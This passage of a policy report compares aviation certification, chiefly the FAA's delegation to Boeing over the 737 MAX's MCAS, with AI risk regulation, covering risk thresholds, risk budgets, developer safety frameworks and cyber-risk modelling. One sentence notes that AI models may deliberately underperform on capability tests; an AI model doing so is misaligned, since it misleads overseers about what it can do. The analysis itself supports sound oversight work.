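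The safety record also counts in favour of the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an international review of the aircraft's certification, noted that American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. Delegation was widespread throughout that time, but the record can't show how much it contributed, since aircraft, training and air traffic control had all improved.

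The main objection is that authorised representatives depend on the company for their pay and careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Delegation also reduces what the regulator knows. An FAA engineer who no longer reviews a system in detail may gradually lose the ability to tell which systems need a detailed review.

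### How Boeing assessed MCAS

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

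MCAS used a sensor that measures the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. A major failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a single fault is allowed to cause it. If Boeing had classified the activation as catastrophic, a design that depended on one sensor would have failed the test, no matter how reliable the sensor was.

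The milder class depended on the pilots recognising a runaway stabiliser and reacting in time, which FAA guidance indicated they should do within four seconds. In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic. The House Committee found that Boeing mentioned this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the company could not find any record that it had told the FAA. The result was a good reason to test more crews under realistic conditions, although one slow response doesn't prove that most crews would fail. Accident investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

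Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. It had designed the function for tight turns at high speed, but during flight tests in 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the maximum movement for each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures after this change. It told the FAA in December 2018 that engineers had considered a false reading from one sensor but had not analysed it in that study, "per Engineering judgment". Boeing's hazard table still contained the earlier limit on the stabiliser's movement. The engineers had judged that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than a single one. In the first crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

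The MAX might have passed its safety assessment even if no representative had been under pressure, because the assumption about pilots came partly from the FAA. But a reviewer who compared the final design with the hazard table should have noticed that the numbers no longer matched.

### What the FAA knew and who approved what

Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem minor. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The House Committee published minutes from 2013 in which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new could bring "greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. An authorised representative, whose job was to protect the FAA's interests, agreed.

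In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, telling the agency that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. By then Boeing was extending MCAS to lower speeds, so the FAA staff responsible for pilot training based their decision on an outdated description.

As the project went on, the FAA handed more of the detailed approval work to Boeing's unit, including approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The FAA itself certified the whole design on 8 March 2017, but it relied heavily on work that Boeing's unit had already approved.

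Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House Committee in 2020 that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the function to the FAA by name and described it as new. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the committee's report, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which had members from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that the information was fragmented and had gone to disconnected groups. In its view, the FAA would probably have asked for a special analysis of MCAS if its technical staff had known the details.

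The review also found that the FAA's "limited involvement" had left it unable to properly assess Boeing's certification work on MCAS, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The team cited signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated staff. It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

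The Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, confirmed much of this account. In a June 2020 report quoted by the House Committee, the Inspector General found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to speed trim that would activate only under limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore gave it little attention. In a second report, in February 2021, the Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that its oversight did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough.

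Delegation explains only part of the failure. After the first crash, FAA staff reviewed the certification of MCAS. Their draft report found that Boeing had broken no rules, but that its documents were so hard to follow that an independent reviewer could not have checked the safety assessment on its own. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that, for complex systems, "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". It took no position on whether delegation was desirable in general, but some of its recommendations would reduce the bureaucracy in the programme that had discouraged engineers at Boeing and the FAA from talking to each other.

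The FAA had also assessed the MAX as a modification of an older aircraft, which let Boeing concentrate on the parts that had changed and those they affected. The technical review found that the FAA followed the procedure correctly, but that the procedure did not adequately address the combined effect of many small changes. An AI developer that releases a new version of an approved model would probably ask for similar treatment.

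### The estimate of 15 crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for a runaway stabiliser, but it did not mention MCAS in the order.

In early December FAA analysts estimated what would happen if Boeing never fixed the software. Assuming that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to an unwanted activation, they expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, that crash rate would be about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

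The analysts presented their estimate to a review board in Seattle on 11 December. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected Boeing to correct the software by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, which brought the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another faulty sensor reading, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

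The House Committee called the decision to keep flying a gamble with the public's safety. The figure of 15 crashes covers 30 years and a much larger fleet, so it doesn't by itself show whether the committee was right. Spread evenly, the crashes come to about 1 per 10,000 aircraft per year. The chance of a crash among 400 aircraft flying until July would have been about 2%. An official could see that as a serious but tolerable risk for a few months, although it seems high when the alternative was to ground a fairly small fleet.

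The assumption about pilots was much weaker. By December 2018 two crews were known to have faced the failure on an airline flight. The first recovered after an extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem. The second, flying the same Lion Air aircraft a day later, crashed. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they fit badly with the assumption that 1 in 100 crews would fail. If half of all crews failed, the estimate would be 50 times higher, and the FAA should have expected about one more crash before July.

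The committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the estimate, partly because the FAA declined to answer. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the estimate's details. He defended the design's reliance on pilots. The FAA had produced its estimate independently of Boeing and still did not change course. An AI regulator would therefore need to decide beforehand who must see a high estimate and what they must do about it.

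### The 2020 law and the 2024 panel

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any later changes to them, and penalizes those that knowingly withhold this information. The FAA must approve each employee chosen for a delegated unit, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Before the FAA delegates certain reviews of critical systems, it must check the assumptions about how people will respond.

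These measures closely match what went wrong with MCAS. The FAA's 2024 guidance also carries out the act's instruction to make manufacturers document failures and pilots' response times more clearly. In December 2022, however, Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX from a new requirement for crew alerts, in return for other safety improvements.

The new limits on hidden failures took much longer. An advisory group finished its recommendations in 2010, the European Union adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA followed in August 2024. In the meantime, manufacturers often dealt with such failures voluntarily. A similar delay in AI would leave a regulator applying rules written for systems no longer in use.

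The 2020 act also created an expert panel to examine safety culture and delegation at Boeing and other manufacturers. In February 2024 the panel made 53 recommendations and reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety. Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members, but the panel found that retaliation was still possible, for example through decisions about salaries.

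A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing fault rather than a mistake in the safety assessment, but the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. In September 2025 the agency sought $3.1 million in fines over the blowout and other alleged violations, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*. Boeing also reached legal settlements over the two crashes.

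### Boeing's delegated powers in 2025 and 2026

The FAA has withdrawn some of the powers it delegated to Boeing, but never all of them. In 2019 it took back the right to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. In May 2025 it renewed the authorisation of Boeing's unit for three years.

In September 2025, the FAA began returning the powers Boeing had lost (FAA, 2025). Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA argued that this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where they could find defects earlier. The argument is reasonable because the certificate is issued at the end of production, when many possible defects are hidden.

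The FAA concluded from eight months of data that its own inspectors and Boeing's representatives were finding similar problems. On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the right to issue certificates for all its MAX and 787 aircraft. By then the FAA had raised the monthly production limit for the MAX to 47 (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, Associated Press).

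Taking turns was a sensible way to test delegation, and better than asking whether Boeing had improved. But Boeing's representatives knew that the FAA was comparing results, and they may have been more careful than they will be in five years. The comparison also covered only finished aircraft, so it can't show whether Boeing's staff would challenge a doubtful assumption in a new design, as the MCAS case required.

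The FAA has kept more of the work on new designs for itself. When it approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The review took almost a decade. The FAA approved the longest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026 after thousands of hours of test flights (OPB, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). Such close review is slow and expensive, and few AI developers would accept the wait. An AI regulator that wanted to delegate could reserve its own staff for new kinds of system and for the assumptions that most affect the result.

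### What ICAO does

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for matters such as airworthiness, pilot licences and confidential incident reporting, but it does not certify aircraft. States put the standards into their own law and must notify ICAO where their rules differ. The state responsible for a design issues the type certificate, and other states can accept that decision or make their own checks.

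Regulators do much of the detailed coordination directly with each other. When the FAA revised section 25.1309 in 2024, nearly all commenting organisations wanted it to match the European rules more closely. Otherwise, a manufacturer that sells in both markets would have to prove the same design safe in two different ways.

Since 1999 ICAO has also audited states, checking whether each has adequate aviation laws, a working regulator and enough qualified inspectors. It publishes the results, and a poor one can embarrass a government and lead other countries to restrict its airlines. But the auditors don't repeat an aircraft's safety assessment, so they were unlikely to find the error in MCAS.

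ICAO could not ground the MAX either. China grounded it on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, a day before the United States did. European regulators then did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again in January 2021. Their independence protected passengers in a way that an audit of the FAA could not have.

An international AI body with ICAO's powers could identify national regulators that lack the staff to check risk models. It would have little to audit in a country with no AI regulator, and someone else would still have to find the mistakes in the risk models.

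## Setting the method and the acceptable level of risk

The NRC and the FAA publish limits, and a company must show that its plant or aircraft stays within them. AI developers mostly choose their own limits. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, while AI relies mainly on self-governance. Newer AI laws require some risk assessment but still let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

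### Limits that developers write for themselves

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. A company can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

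The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the duties on risk modelling. Measure 3.3 commits a signatory to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and to build on the scenarios it has written for each risk. Measure 3.4 requires it to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate can be given as ranges of percentages and euros, but a word such as "moderate" is enough.

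Under Measure 4.1, the signatory sets the limit of acceptable risk, normally by defining tiers for each risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be one the model has not yet reached. The signatory must justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin in case, for example, tests understate the model's abilities or users get around its safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if it finds the risks acceptable.

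The Code therefore commits signatories to modelling risk and to stopping above a limit, but each signatory sets its own limit. The limit is also only loosely tied to the modelling, because a developer has to take its risk estimate into account but doesn't have to include one in its tiers.

American state laws require less. *California SB 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but its only guide to probability is that the risk must be "foreseeable and material".

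The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same duties, but the framework must describe them "in detail". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Question | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the developer model the risk? | Yes, with "state-of-the-art" methods | It must assess catastrophic risk, by a method of its choice |
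| Must it estimate a probability? | Yes, though "unlikely" is enough | No |
| Who sets the limit? | The developer, which must justify it | The developer, which must publish its approach |
| What happens above the limit? | The developer may not proceed until the risk is acceptable | The developer follows its own framework |
| Can the developer change the limit? | Yes, if it records the change and the reason | Yes, if it publishes the change and the reason within 30 days |

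New York can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. It has no comparable penalty for a framework that covers every required topic but sets a lax threshold, so a cautious company lawyer would probably recommend modest promises. Publication encourages stronger promises because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the frameworks, though they can't impose fines.

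There is still a good case for starting with methods that developers set themselves. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), supports letting developers design their risk management while the government verifies what they claim. It points out that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that hasty rules could entrench ineffective policies. Developers can also revise their methods quickly, whereas the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for instance every two years, and AI can change a lot in that time.

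The phrase "state-of-the-art" partly solves that problem, since the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. But somebody has to decide which method is the state of the art. Because there are so few finished risk models, a developer can plausibly argue that its own method qualifies.

### Anthropic's limits in 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

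Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but moved security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves to its industry recommendations.

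Anthropic also changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Previously, the next level was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and reaching it would have required the company to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single, higher threshold, which is a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer promises the written case, though it recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety at the new threshold.

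The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Partly for this reason, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They prefer an openly conditional policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complaining that requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient".

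By 26 May Anthropic had issued three further versions. The February policy lets the company decide when a model has reached the threshold for AI research. Its plans for that point include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but not a pause.

Leaving that decision to the developer can give it a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this problem in its old policy, under which a declaration would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. After February, the consequences of declaring were much lighter. A regulator that wants a threshold to stop a release should therefore expect developers to be reluctant to report that they have crossed it, and should not rely on them alone to measure it.

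These changes did not directly affect what California can enforce, because Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its legal duties. But SB 53 would let Anthropic make a similar change to that framework if it published the change and a justification.

### A public threshold

The main argument for a public threshold is that the public bears most of the risk. Campos and colleagues define *risk tolerance* as the total level of risk from AI systems that society is willing to accept, so they want regulators to set it. Anthropic's policy supports part of this, concluding that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

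Regulators have often set limits late. Behrens and Özcan cite federally owned dams in the United States, which got safety guidelines in 1978, after several major failures that decade.

A regulator can set a public threshold without designing every test. Campos and colleagues translate the threshold into pairs of measurements. A *key risk indicator* measures the danger, for instance by the share of hacking tasks a model completes. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. Once the regulator has fixed the acceptable risk, each score on the risk indicator implies a minimum score on the control indicator.

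Suppose the regulator accepts a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts judge that a model that completes half of the hacking tasks would create a 20% chance without safeguards. The safeguards then have to remove at least half of the risk. If the next model completes nearly all the tasks and would create a 50% chance, they have to remove at least 80% of it:

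50% × (1 − 0.8) = 10%

If the developer can't meet the risk threshold, it has to pause development. The threshold doesn't change with each new model, but the developer can replace its tests and improve its safeguards at any time. This addresses much of the worry about slow regulation.

It is harder to see how a regulator would choose the 10%. A legislature may not want to vote on an acceptable number of deaths, and an agency that picks the number alone may lack a mandate. The NRC's safety goal avoided some of this difficulty by comparing nuclear risk with the other risks people face. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford memo based on a meeting of experts, suggests surveying the people affected or inferring how much risk they accept from their existing choices. Both methods would give rough estimates, and survey answers about unfamiliar catastrophes may depend heavily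 on the question's wording.

Campos and colleagues also advise that, before any regulator acts, developers should state their risk tolerance explicitly, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. If a company publishes a specific limit, such as "at most 1 in 1,000 per year", critics can dispute it.

### Dividing a risk budget

A threshold for each model can fail even if every developer obeys it. Suppose society accepts a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per year that AI causes a certain catastrophe. A regulator then allows each of 15 models to reach that figure. If the risks add, the total is:

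15 × 1/10,000 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 670 per year

That is 15 times what society accepted. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

Fifteen is a realistic number, since the drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that the AI Act's computing-power threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If 300 models were each at the same limit, the total risk would be about 3% per year.

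The risks may not simply add up. If a terrorist group needs help from only one model, and all 15 offer the same help, the later models may add very little risk, and the total would stay closer to 1 in 10,000. But the group might also use one model for planning and another, with weaker safeguards, for the steps the first refused to help with. The combined risk could then exceed the sum of the separate estimates. No single developer can discover this from its own risk model. Caputo and colleagues similarly point out that society accepts risk from all the companies together, but the companies' different methods make it hard to work out the total or each company's share.

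The simplest way to divide the budget is in equal shares, which gives each of the 15 models a limit of 1 in 150,000. The FAA's limit of one in a billion came from a similar division among 100 assumed failures. But new AI models appear every few months, and each would shrink the others' shares, while the list of catastrophic aircraft failures doesn't grow that way. A company could also claim a larger part of the budget by splitting one model into several. Equal shares per company would prevent that, but they would give a firm with a thousand customers the same allowance as one with a billion.

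A regulator could instead give larger shares to models with greater benefits. Caputo and colleagues think benefits should count, but nobody can yet measure them well enough for a proper comparison, in their view. Auctioning the shares would avoid this problem but favour the richest companies.

Whichever rule it chooses, the regulator should probably reserve part of the risk budget for models that anyone can download, since no one can recall all the copies, and for scenarios that risk models omit because nobody has thought of them. If it reserved a quarter of the budget, 15 equal shares of the rest would be 1 in 200,000 each.

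### Total risk or added risk

A developer may object that its model adds almost no risk because a competitor already sells one that is just as dangerous. This is an argument for counting *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds, rather than total risk. The argument has some merit, because refusing the new model would deprive users of its benefits and might hardly reduce the danger.

But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can rise without limit. Suppose a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. Ten releases at that limit use up the budget of 1 in 10,000. Fifteen exceed it by 50%, even though each release followed the rule.

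Counting only the total has the opposite fault, because once the budget is full, the regulator would have to reject a newcomer's model even if it were safer than those on the market and likely to replace them. The NRC limits both the increase and the total, and an AI regulator could do the same. It could also credit a model that reduces the total, for example by helping defenders more than attackers.

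Existing rules treat marginal risk unevenly. SB 53 excludes the risk from information that people could get in similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't claim the exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's risk reports assess both total risk and the marginal risk its models add. If the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This is a useful safeguard, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance, and neither can control how much other developers add to the total risk.

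### Standards from an international body

Competition between countries creates the same problem as competition between companies. A government with a strict limit may fear that developers will move elsewhere, and its citizens would still be exposed to models that other countries approved. If ten countries each accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of a pandemic that would spread worldwide, everyone could face up to ten times that risk.

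Touzet and colleagues leave open whether AI needs an equivalent of ICAO or the IAEA, but others have made specific proposals. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, suggested an authority like the IAEA that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed an organisation closer to ICAO that would certify countries rather than companies. Its members could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. This trade penalty would give countries some reason to meet the standards, though it would work poorly if a country with leading developers did not join.

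An international standard for the method is easier to imagine than an international risk threshold. Even in nuclear power, national authorities set their own limits. According to Behrens and Özcan, France's limit for the frequency of reactor failure is a tenth of the American one. Food safety is similar. Two United Nations agencies maintain common standards, but countries adopt them with significant variation, and poorer countries often lack the resources for comprehensive rules.

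A common method for AI would already help. If every developer had to cover the same core scenarios and express the results in the same units, regulators could add up the estimates and see how much of a risk budget remained. Existing rules could also help bring such a standard into use. SB 53 and RAISE require developers to describe how they incorporate international standards, and the Code allows signatories to rely on those standards where they address the same issues.

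The process would be slow. ICAO published its first safety management manual in 2006, and the corresponding international standard did not apply until 2013. A standard that locked in the modelling methods of 2026 for seven years could do more harm than good. An international body could avoid some of that harm by specifying the format of the results and the minimum set of scenarios without prescribing the modelling techniques.

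### Whether the numbers mean anything

Critics of numerical thresholds can reasonably object that nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 3,000 when the catastrophe has never happened. Suppose a developer's experts put the yearly risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 lies in the middle of that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether the risk is below the threshold, and a developer under pressure could report only the lower half of the range.

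The regulator can prevent that by stating which part of the range must meet the threshold. If the rule uses the upper end, this developer fails until it has better evidence or better safeguards. This rule gives developers an incentive to do research that narrows the range, but also to understate their uncertainty.

A regulator can often place a risk in a broad band when it can't defend an exact figure. Caputo and colleagues sketch tiers that combine likelihood with severity. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The edges of such bands cause the same disputes as any other threshold. Bands without numbers are worse, because companies may disagree about whether the same risk is "moderate" or "high".

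Capability tests are a more measurable substitute, and both the Code and the state laws already build on them. Caputo and colleagues would use numerical estimates where possible, scenarios where not, and capability tiers only as a last resort. They consider cyberattacks a good candidate for numerical estimates, because victims report many incidents and minor attacks will probably come before major ones. The severity of a loss of control is much harder to estimate. Capability tests also become less informative as models improve. Touzet and colleagues warn that models may score near the maximum on existing tests or deliberately underperform on them.

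For the worst harms, a regulator could use a deterministic ban instead of probabilities. No developer can yet prove that a catastrophe is impossible, but a ban can depend on something inspectors can check. Financial regulators do something similar when they specify a severe recession and test whether a bank would survive it. An AI regulator could specify an attack, such as a skilled team spending a month trying to break a model's safeguards, and forbid release if the team succeeds. The regulator would still have to choose the team's skill level and deadline, and a weaker team or a shorter deadline would mean accepting more risk.

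## Building the AI risk model

A ban that depends on inspections covers only the harms that inspectors can test for. Somebody has to build a risk model for the rest, and no single party has all the information needed. Developers know what their AI models can do, governments know about attackers, and victims and insurers know what attacks cost.

The most detailed published attempt at an AI risk model comes from SaferAI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models of nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers but explain how they got them.

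### Choosing scenarios

SaferAI's team classified attacks by attacker, target and method. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations in their methodology paper. With help from four cybersecurity experts, they chose nine, favouring attacks that were common in the past, realistic for the attacker, and likely to benefit from AI.

Governments could help a lot with building the risk model, because intelligence agencies may know which groups are planning attacks and what resources they have. The developer is best placed to notice that a new AI model makes a previously impossible attack possible. SaferAI had to work mostly from public data.

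Its selection therefore leans towards familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues defend this for a forecast of about 12 months because they expect new kinds of attack to be a fairly small part of the risk in that period. That expectation is plausible for one year but less so with each new generation of AI models. A reviewer should suspect missing scenarios if every listed scenario resembles a past incident, if the list stays the same from one AI model to the next, or if the total includes no allowance for unlisted routes. SaferAI set that allowance to zero for simplicity.

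*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a more systematic search for risks. An assessor examines how the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use could each lead to harm. The assessor also works backwards from the parts of society that could suffer. A workbook combines the assessor's risk estimates into a report card for the whole system.

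Murray and colleagues object that a wide search produces a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios, but analysts could use it to find candidates and then model only the most serious in detail.

### Breaking a scenario into steps

SaferAI describes each attack with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success, and the damage per success. It splits the probability of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Typical steps are getting into a network and then moving from one computer to another. SaferAI includes a step only if failing at it would stop the attack.

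Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI model. But a specialist who is asked whether state hackers would get into a network can consider every route, including ones no analyst has written down. If the analyst splits the question into two named routes, the model leaves out the others.

Outside specialists usually know these steps better than an AI developer does. The developer knows where its safeguards would interrupt them, for example by refusing a request or closing an account. SaferAI leaves safeguards out of its models and assumes attackers have full use of the AI system's abilities.

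*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) instead structures the problem with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others, and applies its analysis to phishing. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks to combine its estimates.

The closest published work by a developer is probably a 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which measures cost instead of probability. According to Murray and colleagues, the team drew on more than 12,000 real cases and looked for bottlenecks, the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources. They then measured how much AI reduces the cost of each one. This shows where AI helps attackers most, but not the expected damage, which a regulator could compare with a risk threshold.

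### Estimating each step

The analyst first needs a baseline, which is the risk without AI. The data are poor because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. One specialist reviewed each of SaferAI's baselines. To test the review process, the team gave a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, though a single reviewer might miss a figure that someone had altered only slightly.

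The team then estimated how much AI changes each figure. It asked specialists what an attacker could achieve with an AI model that solves tasks up to a given difficulty in two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, each specialist made about 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence. The specialists then discussed and revised their answers.

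The team invited 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. This one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. A large AI company can easily afford the $10,000, but the shortage of willing specialists is a real constraint.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI raises the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

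In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in late 2025 raised the expected damage. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. The estimated damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI estimator's rationale was that current tools might hinder a skilled attacker. But its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the rare, expensive cases and lowered the average, so the drop may be weak evidence about real attacks.

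The human panel made mistakes too. One specialist gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that researchers have not yet explored how expert elicitation should be used for frontier AI or what its limits are.

### Who supplies each figure

An invented example shows how much depends on each estimate. Criminals make 200 attacks a year on large companies. Without AI, 0.5% succeed, and each success costs $50 million. With AI, 0.8% succeed. The expected loss rises from $50 million to $80 million a year, so AI adds $30 million:

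200 × (0.8% − 0.5%) × $50 million = $30 million

If the modeller puts the AI-assisted rate at 0.65%, the added loss halves to $15 million. If the rate is 0.8% but AI also leads criminals to make 300 attacks, the total loss is $120 million and the added loss is $70 million.

| Figure | Who knows most about it | Who gains by shading it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 attacks without AI | Police, intelligence agencies, security firms | Security firms may prefer a high count, which helps sales |
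| 0.5% success without AI | Security firms and attacked companies | The developer gains from a high figure, which makes AI's contribution look smaller |
| 0.8% success with AI | The developer, from its tests; outside specialists | The developer gains from a low figure |
| 300 attacks with AI | Intelligence agencies; the developer, from usage records | The developer gains by leaving the count at 200 |
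| $50 million per success | Victims and insurers | Victims may play losses down in public; an insurer may prefer a high figure to justify its premiums |

Small changes to several inputs can combine into a large change in the result. Suppose the developer keeps the count at 200, raises the baseline rate to 0.55%, lowers the AI-assisted rate to 0.7%, and uses $40 million per success. No input has changed by more than a fifth, but the added loss falls from $30 million to $12 million.

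The loss figures can vary even more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totalled $16.6 billion. The two figures cover different things, but a modeller who relied on reported losses alone would probably understate the harm badly.

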